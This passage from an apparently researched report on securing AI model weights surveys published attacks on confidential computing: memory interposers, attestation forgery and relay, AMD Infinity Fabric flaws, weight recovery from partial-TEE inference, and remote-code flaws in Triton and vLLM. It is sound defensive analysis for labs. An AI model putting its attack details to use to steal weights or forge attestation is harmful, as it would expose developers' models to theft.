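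| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Protection attacked | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Broke attestation |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including attestation keys on Intel |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
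| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory, and control of the host's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, application keys on both |

A state is limited less by the price of the equipment than by whether it can get someone to the machine. An operation with a budget of $1 billion could easily have afforded the $170,000 version. Low prices mean that criminals and hobbyists can attempt these attacks too, and that a state doesn't need to send a specialist with rare equipment into the building. A state's engineers could presumably also build something better than a second-hand device that watches one channel.

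### Reading the weights themselves

None of the four attacks stole a large AI model. Eavesdropping on memory traffic is a poor way to copy one, and the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights is a much easier target. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary. The inference code also normally writes each weight to memory only once, so an eavesdropper gets few repetitions to compare.

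Weights in CPU memory are still not safe from such attacks. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. Battering RAM is a greater threat here than the listening attacks because it lets the attacker access protected memory without having to guess what the ciphertext means.

An AI accelerator's memory is harder to reach because it sits in a sealed package with no socket for an interposer. De Meulemeester and Wilke list highly integrated memory and stronger cryptography as the two principled defences against attacks like BadRAM. No published attack has read plaintext weights from memory inside a GPU package.

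An attacker would have to open the package without destroying the chip and then connect to extremely fine, fast wiring. A hobbyist probably couldn't do this, but specialists at a state laboratory might, and the weights may be unencrypted on that wiring. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, so it makes no promise about whether the GPU would resist one. The lack of a published attack is therefore weaker evidence that the GPU is safe than it would be if NVIDIA had invited researchers to test this protection and they had failed to break it.

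An attacker can usually avoid the GPU package by forging the CPU's attestation and taking the weights on the CPU side. The accelerator design in the draft SL5 standard would prevent this. An attacker would then have to forge the accelerator's attestation or get inside the chip, and neither cheap interposers nor stolen Intel keys would help.

### One captured machine

Guarding a lab's servers may not stop an attacker who can extract a key from a different server. If the key release service accepts any genuine, up-to-date chip, a state can buy a server of the right type and extract the attestation key in its own laboratory. It can work for months without setting off an alarm, and if it ruins the first server it can buy another. The lab's machines remain untouched, so inspecting them would not reveal the extraction.

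Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor has sold a million processors of a certain type and a lab owns 1,000 of them. A service that accepts any genuine processor of that type depends on the physical security of all one million, including those in second-hand shops and hostile countries, but the lab's guards protect only 0.1 percent of them.

A list of approved machines, which also helps against stolen keys, closes this gap. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of CPUs in physically secure places, and Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. For the lab in the example, an attacker would then need physical access to one of the lab's 1,000 machines, which it can guard, instead of any one of a million.

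This takes little effort and seems to be the most valuable single precaution against the attacks published so far, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who is guarding the listed machine.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Attestation normally shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote customer can't tell whether a TEE is in the expected data centre or someone has relayed its attestation from elsewhere. The TEE.fail researchers relayed their borrowed NVIDIA attestation in this way.

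The same gap allows diversion attacks on attested TLS, which send a client's data to the wrong machine. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate showing that it belongs to the bank. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two protocols that add attestation to this process, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard. In both, the server sends attestation evidence instead of the usual certificate. The client learns that it is connected to a TEE running the approved software, but not whose TEE it is.

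*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes an attack by someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker can redirect a connection intended for a particular provider to the compromised machine. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed how to get such a key from a current machine for under $1,000. These keys might have seemed harder to get when Sardar's team reported the attack in February 2025.

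For example, a lab in London might want to load its model onto a provider's server in Frankfurt. An attacker who controls part of the network diverts the connection to a server in another country and presents a report signed with an extracted key. The lab sends the secret to that server, and the server in Frankfurt never receives a connection.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, published by Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, objects to headlines claiming that the technology's core trust mechanism is broken. It says the researchers broke one way of constructing a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Sardar's own analysis partly supports it. In slides from March, Sardar (2026) lists diversion attacks on designs that attest before or during the opening exchange of a connection, but no known attacks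 in the usual case on designs that attest afterwards, when the server has already proved its identity in the ordinary way.

So engineers can probably repair the protocol for a customer who trusts the provider and fears an outsider on the network. If the provider is dishonest, an ordinary certificate doesn't help, because the provider holds the matching private key and can install it on any machine. In that case, the lab needs to recognise the individual chip.

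Several proposals would add evidence of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* aims to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were already adopting checks on location or on individual CPUs after learning of TEE.fail.

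These checks would defeat an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home. But somebody has to vouch for the machine's location, usually the company that runs the building. Customers adopted confidential computing partly to avoid trusting that company. They would now have to trust it again, but only to put the machine in a secure room and keep attackers away from it. An outside auditor can check that more easily than what every administrator does.

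### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel says its memory encryption was not meant to stop these attacks, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel's notice to customers, *TEE.fail* (2025), does not change this position, though it lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

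The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replies in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is the threat such products are supposed to address. He had described them as a way to keep a cloud provider from seeing its customers' computations, and a cloud provider has physical access to all of its machines.

The record supports the vendors, because Intel published the limitation in a 2021 paper, four years before the attacks. Schneier is closer to the truth about what customers were led to expect. The same paper begins by explaining that cloud companies would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". A customer who read only that sentence would not guess that the protection fails against an employee with a €50 device. Both sides agree that the hardware doesn't stop this attacker, so the dispute matters little to a lab deciding where to put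 its weights.

Intel's recent server processors have an optional integrity mode, which Intel says can provide additional protection against attacks that use overlapping addresses, such as Battering RAM. The integrity check detects altered data, so it doesn't stop an interposer that only reads data. TEE.fail succeeded on the fifth-generation Xeon, which offers this mode.

Programmers can also make secrets harder to recognise by storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. A comment under Schneier's post quotes this as a short-term remedy for TEE.fail. It doubles the memory required for that data, but could be worthwhile for the few programs that handle keys, provided that their programmers find every place where a secret reaches memory.

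A real solution requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor*, written almost a year after TEE.fail, still describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic. Attackers have also found other ways to get the same keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD server processors using only software.

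### Guards and locks at the lab's own site

The vendors advise keeping attackers away from the machines. A lab can do this best in its own building. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what this would take, and it bases its secure rooms on ICD 705, a US intelligence directive.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following an authorised person inside. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so a single corrupt technician could not open a server unobserved. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

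The draft also covers attackers who pick up radio emissions or changes in power use without entering. It requires radio shielding for the rooms, a power supply that filters out these signals, and separate shielding for the racks that hold the weights. It also bans wireless devices. Cables carrying traffic from the machines that hold the weights must run through hardened, alarmed conduits when they leave the secure area, even though the traffic is encrypted.

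These measures would make the published attacks very difficult. Schneier's post lists TEE.fail as taking three minutes, which is less than the alarm response time, but this can hardly include all the preparation. The intruder would also need control of the kernel. Fitting a device between a memory module and its slot generally requires switching the server off, which erases the weights from memory and forces the machine to attest again before it can reload them. A lab could treat any unexplained shutdown as a possible attack and withhold the key until someone has inspected the machine.

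Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection inside the accelerators, covering the memory as well as the compute cores, because the room's physical security could fail. The draft lets each lab choose the mechanism based on its assessment of the risk, but a lab can't add tamper protection to a chip after buying it.

The staff are harder to secure than the room. The two-person rule fails if a state recruits both people, or if one distracts the other. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own facility provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

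An attacker could also implant an interposer in the server before delivery, and deterministic encryption could make the ciphertext it captures useful. The lab's physical security would not keep out a device that arrived inside the server. A logic analyser is too bulky to hide inside a memory module, but the Battering RAM device is a small circuit board, and a state could presumably make it smaller. Inspecting the memory modules before installation would help, and is much easier than inspecting the inside of a processor.

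### Rented clouds and foreign sites

A large cloud provider also has fences, guards and cameras, and strong commercial reasons to keep strangers out, but its own technicians routinely open servers and replace memory. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM could be carried out by data-centre maintenance staff or through large-scale government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed, and that the attack leaves no trace. The customer can't see who has opened a machine, and a shutdown that would be suspicious at the lab's own site might be ordinary maintenance at the provider's.

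A state would need to recruit or place only one suitable technician, though that person would also need administrator access or a colleague who had it. A customer can make this harder by renting whole machines, listing their processors individually and asking the provider to follow a two-person rule for those racks. Confidential computing includes none of these measures, and a lab would have to negotiate for them and rely on the provider or an auditor to confirm they were in place. The technology still protects the weights from remote intruders and administrators who never visit the building, a group that probably outnumbers the technicians.

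At a site in a hostile or easily pressured country, locks and guards may not help. The local government can take a server away, or have its engineers fit an interposer before anyone switches the machine on, which avoids an unexpected shutdown. Even a true assurance from the operator that the machine is in a secure room doesn't rule this out. A list of approved processors doesn't help either, because the government has access to a processor on the list.

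The lab can keep the key release service in its own country, but it has to send the key for the model to run. With today's processors, a lab should assume that a government with this much access can get the key or the weights from the CPU side. To prevent this, the lab would need an accelerator that decrypts the weights itself and resists attack by a well-equipped laboratory with physical possession of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers for something close to this, though for machines inside a guarded room. Until such accelerators exist, a lab that sends a model to a country whose government has this access should choose one whose theft it could accept.

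## Flaws in the isolation that software can reach

An interposer attack requires physical access to the machine, but a flaw in the processor may let an attacker read protected memory remotely. The attacker needs control of the host, as the cloud operator or an intruder with the operator's privileges. Confidential computing is meant to protect data from this attacker, so vendors can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope, as they do interposer attacks. They usually issue fixes.

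### How Fabricked disables AMD's protection

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, but encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from moving or overwriting the encrypted data. SEV-SNP therefore also uses a table in main memory, the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page. The hardware checks this table on every access. AMD's security processor, a small separate computer inside the chip, fills in the table when it starts SEV-SNP.

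The security processor's writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. Routing rules determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device such as a network card. The boot firmware sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker supplies it and knows what the board contains. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, since a cloud operator can replace it. Before the operating system starts, the firmware is supposed to ask the security processor to lock the rules.

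*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes two mistakes that together defeat this arrangement. The security processor never checked that the firmware had requested the lock. When the security processor made a request, the fabric also applied the device rules first, even if the request was for memory. Malicious firmware can therefore skip the lock, and the attacker can then add a device rule that covers the table's addresses. When the security processor writes the table's first entries, they go to a device instead of memory. The table is never set up, but the security processor detects no error and the machine reports that SEV-SNP has started.

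The researchers, from ETH Zurich, used this in two ways. AMD provides a debugging mode in which the hypervisor can have a virtual machine's memory decrypted. The attestation report shows customers whether this mode is on, so the researchers turned it on after the attestation. The setting is stored in an encrypted record, and each time they overwrote the record there was a 50 percent chance of turning the mode on. They could repeat this until it worked, without the virtual machine detecting it. Over 1,006 trials, it took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

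In their other demonstration, they forged an attestation by starting an altered virtual machine and replacing its recorded measurement with that of an approved one. This worked every time. A dishonest operator could use the debugging mode to read the key to a model's weights from memory, or use the forgery to trick the lab into sending the key to a program the operator wrote.

AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), identifies it as CVE-2025-54510. The bulletin's summary mentions only some Zen 5 processors, but the bulletin lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to the first generation with SEV-SNP. The researchers reported the flaw on 3 August 2025. AMD released the main server fixes between 26 November and 15 December, 115 to 134 days later, and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026.

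AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and classed it as a threat to integrity but not confidentiality, although the researchers had shown how to read protected memory. A lab that installs updates in order of severity score could be late to fix this flaw.

Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to hear about such a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, even though the provider may be the attacker. The researchers told only AMD and left the company to coordinate with everyone else. During the months this took, a customer's attestation checks would have accepted a vulnerable machine as fully up to date.

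Having to replace the boot firmware is an obstacle for an outside intruder, because many motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker. It is a much smaller obstacle for a large cloud provider, which often designs its own boards.

### Two more attacks over the same network

The same laboratory reported a second attack on the Infinity Fabric 54 days after the first. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes how the hypervisor redirects an ordinary memory address to a device inside the chip, then requests a routine operation on that address from the security processor. The hypervisor has no permission to write to the device, but the security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, so its write succeeds. The researchers used such writes to switch off a check that keeps outside devices away from protected memory. They could then forge attestations and enable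 debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors within 25 milliseconds.

In September 2026 the researchers published a third attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the project's website, explains that the attack sends both the security processor's reads and its writes to a device the attacker controls. The device can return the answers that the startup checks expect while the real memory stays unprotected. The attacker can again read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

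The recurrence suggests that AMD's problem is partly architectural. The security processor depends on a network that its adversary partly configures, and patching one misuse of that network may leave others possible. Giersfeld and colleagues propose specific fixes for their attack but also call for design changes.

Nobody has shown a similar attack on Intel's TDX. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to try but could not examine how Intel checks the routing, because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They cite a Google review that considered malicious boot firmware and found no weakness in TDX, though the reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

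### Other flaws since 2018

The table lists other attacks that need only software and control of the host. It draws mostly on Schlüter and colleagues and on *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which both review past work. It leaves out the interposers and the AMD microcode flaw, and it is far from complete.

| Made public | Attack | TEE | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel SGX | The processor's habit of working ahead let outside code read protected data, including attestation keys |
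| 2019 | Plundervolt | Intel SGX | Software lowered the processor's voltage, causing errors that gave away keys |
| 2021 | CipherLeaks | AMD SEV-SNP | Repeated ciphertext revealed what a virtual machine was processing |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Intel SGX | A component that handles interrupts returned leftover protected data |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | A faulty instruction let the host undo a virtual machine's recent changes to memory |
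| 2024 | WeSee | AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's kernel acted on false interrupts from the host |
| 2024 | TDXdown | Intel TDX | The host could still run a virtual machine one instruction at a time and count its steps |
| 2025 | TDXploit | Intel TDX | New methods of single-stepping made attacks through the cache possible |
| 2025 | RMPocalypse | AMD SEV-SNP | A gap during startup let the host put false entries in the Reverse Map Table |
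| 2026 | StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | The host could shift the pointer a program uses to find its working data |
| 2026 | TELESCOPE | Intel TDX | Activity counters on a neighbouring core leaked protected data |
| 2026 | SKYFALL | AMD SEV-SNP | A shortcut for searching the cache exposed a virtual machine's leftover data |

These attacks differ greatly in how useful they would be to a thief. Some give access to all of a virtual machine's memory. Others leak a little data at a time or depend on how the victim's program behaves, although a small leak may be enough to get a decryption key.

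### Whether states hold flaws that nobody has published

Published flaws are good evidence that today's machines contain flaws nobody has announced, because every flaw in the table was present in machines before it was announced. They can't directly prove that intelligence services have secret flaws of their own, though people often infer this from the new flaws researchers publish every year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish three serious flaws a year and that each has been in customers' machines for four years by then. At any moment, those machines would contain about 12 serious flaws that researchers have yet to publish. Real flaws can go unpublished for at least that long. The Hacker News reports that StackWarp affects every AMD generation from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5. AMD began selling the first processors with SEV-SNP in 2021.

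A state-level operation should be able to find some of these flaws. The Fabricked paper has three authors, while an OC5 operation has up to 1,000 people and may also have stolen design documents. Vendors' announcements can also provide leads. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in 2026, presents the first working exploit for a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. The researchers chose the flaw by searching old AMD bulletins for promising entries, and a state could have read the same bulletin in 2021.

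States are also known to keep such discoveries secret. The NSA used a Windows flaw for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool for it in 2017. That year, the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 zero-day exploits, which lasted 6.9 years on average, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6 percent of a stockpile each year. But their data came from ordinary software, and AI systems that find software flaws may since have shortened these lifetimes.

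One weakness of this argument is that a long record of published flaws partly reflects how many researchers are looking and how much they can inspect. AMD has published much of its security firmware, and Schlüter and colleagues chose to study it for that reason, so counting flaws would make the more open company look worse. Another weakness is that each discovery removes a flaw from use once the vendor fixes it, so a steady record could mean that fewer remain. Vendors also find some flaws themselves. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* describes one that AMD found internally and published in November 2025, which could let a protected virtual machine use outdated address information left by another.

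There is little sign so far that researchers are running out of new flaws to find. The attacks on the Infinity Fabric came in quick succession, and *SKYFALL* exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of attacks. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that SKYFALL and Mior became public in the same week.

No published evidence shows that any particular state knows of a secret flaw in a given TEE. But a lab protecting weights for several years has to consider the flaws a state could find in that time as well as those it already knows. It seems reasonable to plan for a state-level attacker that knows of at least one usable flaw, but not to put a precise probability on it.

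### Updates and the exclusion of old firmware

A lab can benefit from a fix only if it can tell which machines have it. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked therefore gives, for each processor series, the lowest firmware version that a customer's key release service should accept.

The operator might respond by running old firmware and passing it off as new. AMD tries to prevent this by giving each firmware version a different signing key. The chip hashes a root secret repeatedly, and newer firmware receives a value that has been hashed fewer times. If version 9 receives the secret hashed once, version 8 receives it hashed twice. Version 9 can compute version 8's value by hashing its own again, but version 8 can't feasibly compute version 9's, because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks into version 8 can therefore sign only as version 8 or older.

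*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows how this failed on the EPYC 7003 series. The researchers ran their own program on the security processor by using the flaw from the 2021 bulletin, which is in boot code that AMD can't change after manufacture. AMD had prevented software from reading the fuses that store the root secret, but not from altering them, so the researchers altered the fuses and used the effects to recover the secret bit by bit. Anyone who has the secret can sign as any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet written.

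AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. A lab whose key service accepts these processors is still exposed, since an attacker can use old firmware to extract the secret, then use it to sign as if running the newest version. The lab can avoid this by refusing the whole EPYC 7003 series. The published attack does not cover later generations, but a bulletin from AMD (2026) lists a separate flaw that could let a privileged attacker return a machine to older firmware.

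Updates and version checks work well against criminals who use published attacks, but much less well against a state that knows of an unpublished flaw, because no update exists to fix it.

### What outsiders could examine in NVIDIA's GPU protection

When a model is running, most of its weights are in GPU memory, and NVIDIA keeps secret much of how that memory is protected. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct the design from patents, public talks and the messages between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. They tested a single H100 GPU attached to an AMD confidential virtual machine.

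Several protections did what NVIDIA claims. A firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers, the locations through which software configures the chip. Of the roughly 4.2 million locations the team scanned, 7.94 percent returned non-zero data with the protection off and 0.02 percent with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what the 1,042 locations that still return data do, and the team asked the company why they are still visible.

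The team then examined six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The host can't read the contents but can see and alter queue information, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Timing could reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when an error occurs, but not its contents |
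| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Some queue information is exposed, though signature checks may prevent misuse |
| Erasing of freed memory | The host can see the commands and tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU | Unknown |

None of these leaks exposed a model's weights or a decryption key. But the route marked unknown carries the weights and the programs that process them. Most of the work happens inside NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues could only reason about how the protection ought to work. They also couldn't test several GPUs working together, which a frontier model needs, because their system didn't support it.

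Their study is therefore mildly reassuring about what they could see, but it offers no independent evidence on the route that matters most for theft. A state that has stolen NVIDIA's source code could examine that route more thoroughly than a customer can.

Gu and colleagues also note that the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attack like Fabricked that breaks the virtual machine's isolation undermines the GPU's protection too.

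### Side channels that reveal weights

Before confidential computing reached GPUs, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by watching unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe links. Gu and colleagues say that encrypting these links has made such attacks harder. Encrypted data can still leak information if an attacker can see patterns in it.

HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, exploits the repeated ciphertexts that SEV-SNP's deterministic encryption produces. On processors without AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature, the hypervisor can read these ciphertexts without any device being attached to the machine. Schlüter and colleagues list HyperTheft as leaking a neural network's weights and a related attack, CipherSteal, as revealing users' inputs.

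HyperTheft is a less immediate threat to the largest models because it depends on ciphertext in CPU memory. Most of a frontier model's computation uses GPU memory that the host can't read even in encrypted form. Attacks on the GPU itself, such as those that use its cache, typically assume that the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim. A lab can prevent this by renting whole GPUs, unless the attacker has already broken into its virtual machine. As with interposers, the key that decrypts the weights is probably an easier target than the weights themselves.

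### Designs that keep only part of a model inside

To protect a model on a phone or a customer's server whose GPU has no confidential computing, some developers keep a small, secret part of the work inside a CPU's TEE and send the heavy arithmetic to the GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu broke a widely used form of this design in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

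In one such system, TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles the weights into a secret order, stored only in the TEE, before giving them to the GPU. For part of each layer, the TEE takes the numbers the model is working on, adds random noise, shuffles them to match the weights and sends them to the GPU. If *a* stands for the original numbers, *m* for the noise and *W* for the weights, the GPU returns (*a* + *m*)*W*, which equals *aW* + *mW*. The TEE then subtracts *mW* to get *aW*.

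Calculating *mW* for completely new noise would require the same large multiplication that the TEE is meant to avoid. Designers therefore calculate the effects of a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in random proportions. The mixtures look random but always keep some of the original patterns' structure.

A small example shows why this is unsafe. Suppose the TEE has only one stored pattern, which adds twice as much noise to the second number as to the first. It might hide the numbers 5 and 4 by sending 15 and 24, and later by sending 42 and 78. Twice the first number minus the second is 6 for both messages and for the original numbers, because the noise cancels out. Real systems use more patterns and much longer lists of numbers, but an attacker who collects enough messages can work out the patterns in a similar way.

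Saini and colleagues used this to discover the secret order and recover the weights. They obtained the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion parameters. A related attack defeats systems that hide test calculations among the real ones to check whether the GPU is returning correct results.

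This result doesn't carry over to a system that keeps the whole model inside protected hardware. Saini and colleagues assume a perfect TEE and exploit only what it sends to an untrusted GPU. A full design also protects the GPU, which computes on the unmasked values where the host can't see them. A standard cipher encrypts data passing between the CPU and GPU, with a new starting value for every message, so there is no reused noise to cancel. An attacker would have to break the isolation instead, as Fabricked does.

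## Exploiting the inference code that is allowed to read the weights

An attacker who can't break the isolation might be able to take over the inference code running inside it. They would then be able to read the decrypted weights, even though the memory would stay encrypted, the host still couldn't access it, and the attestation report would remain accurate. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that confidential computing ensures verified software is running but doesn't prevent vulnerabilities in it.

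Attestation can't reveal a mistake that was already in the code when the lab approved it, because the approved hash is the hash of the code with the mistake.

An attacker who takes over the whole virtual machine may also be able to get the decryption key, even if the loader erased its copy after use. They could request the key again with a new key pair. The attestation report would pass because it describes the software that started, which is still the approved software. A key service can prevent this by refusing a second release until the machine has restarted. Some TEEs, including Intel's TDX, also let software add to the recorded measurements after startup, so that later reports no longer match the approved values. Neither precaution protects the weights already in memory.

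### How outsiders' data reaches the code

A model is useful only if it accepts data from outside. The table shows the main kinds.

| Input | Who can influence it | Code that handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and request settings | Users | Web server, serving framework |
| Images, video and inputs already converted to numbers | Users | Media decoders, serving framework |
| Network replies | The host, which carries all the traffic | Programs that look up addresses, open encrypted connections and contact the key service |
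| Messages from other machines running the same model | The host, or anyone on the internal network | Serving framework, shared caches |
| Model files | Whoever supplies the model | PyTorch (a library for running neural networks), serving framework |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in the code that parses any of this data could let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE or copy its memory. A hostile host can attempt this without being a user of the model, by posing as the server that a program inside the TEE is trying to reach and sending it a malformed reply. Encryption only partly prevents this, because address lookups and parts of the exchange that opens an encrypted connection are often unencrypted.

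Model files pose less danger to a lab that serves only its own model, because the loader can detect and reject an encrypted file that someone has altered. They are more dangerous on a research cluster where staff load models from public websites.

A parser interprets the bytes in a file. An image file might include its width and height, which the program uses to reserve memory for the image. If the program then copies in more data than fits, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which could include the address of the instructions the program will run next. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can redirect the program while it keeps all its permissions, which for inference code include reading the weights.

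The attacker then needs to get the weights out. In a rented cloud, the inference code sends its answers through the host's network, so a hostile host could collect the weights if the compromised code sent them in place of answers. At a lab's own site, the attacker might still have to get past a cap on outgoing data.

### Millions of lines of code

Linux, the usual operating system inside a confidential virtual machine, has a kernel of about 40 million lines of code, most of them for devices the virtual machine never uses. The open-source part of NVIDIA's GPU driver had nearly a million lines when the company released it in 2022. PyTorch has a few million lines, and vLLM, a popular open-source serving framework, has several hundred thousand. These rough totals include tests and unused features, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a flaw in any software that runs inside the TEE endangers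 everything there.

Suppose, for illustration, that an average of one exploitable flaw remains in every 100,000 lines an attacker can reach. A system with two million reachable lines would have about 20 flaws. A loader of 20,000 lines would average 0.2, so most such loaders would have none.

The code also changes constantly. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists 584 changes by 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. An auditor who approved the previous version would have to examine all these changes and how they interact with the rest of the code.

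### Serious flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, describes how an outsider without an account could take over a server running Triton, NVIDIA's open-source software for serving models. A very large request produced an error message containing the private name of a memory area that Triton used internally. Triton also lets customers share memory with it to speed up requests, but it didn't check whether the area a customer named belonged to them. An attacker could therefore supply the private name and read or change Triton's internal data. Wiz found several ways to get from there to full control of the server, and lists model theft as one possible result.

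Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May and NVIDIA released fixes on 4 August, 81 days later. According to SecurityWeek, two of the three flaws are rated high severity and the third medium. A lab that assessed each flaw separately would have underestimated the danger of combining them.

Other researchers found more ways into Triton around the same time. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), dated 20 August, describes a flaw shown at a hacking contest that, combined with others, lets an attacker run code with full administrator rights. In September, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed another flaw in how Triton handled model names.

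A flaw in vLLM became public on 2 February 2026. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random locations, so that an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message revealing one of these locations. That cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a separate image decoder to run their own code.

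OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) rates the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10 and says a malicious video link was enough to exploit it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because the attacker needs no account and no action by a user. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1, but Red Hat, which sells products containing vLLM, was still adding security notices to the NVD entry on 29 June, almost five months after the flaw became public.

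The next table lists other serious flaws from 2026. Its sources are OffSeq's *LMCache* and *CVE-2026-111391* (both 2026), Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, the NixOS security tracker, the listing site vuln.today, and Faisal's news report *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026).

| Software | Flaw | Severity | Which systems were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Outsiders could use the model without the required password | 9.1 | Versions 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 |
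| vLLM | A malicious model repository could run code | 8.8 | Those loading either of two types of model |
| vLLM | Ordinary requests could run code | 8.8 | Certain multi-machine systems with a non-default cache |
| LMCache, which stores work for reuse between requests | Outsiders could run code (October) | Critical | Those using its multiprocess mode |
| SGLang, a serving framework | Outsiders could run Python code (October) | Critical | Versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 |
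| llama.cpp, software for running models on local machines | Outsiders could run code (November) | 9.8 | Those exposing an optional component that spreads work across machines |

Several flaws got around settings that were supposed to make the software safe, so an audit of the settings alone would have missed them. PyTorch has an option to load only the weights from a file and ignore any program code, but Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious file run code anyway. vLLM has a setting that refuses code supplied with a model, but Rapid7 reports that two vLLM files ignored it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a vLLM security check written as a type of statement that Python removes when it runs in optimised mode.

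Some fixes were also incomplete. Rapid7 says the vLLM flaw it describes remained after attempts to fix two earlier ones. NixOS lists another flaw, in the handling of inputs already converted to numbers. It remained because the 2025 fix only switched the feature off by default.

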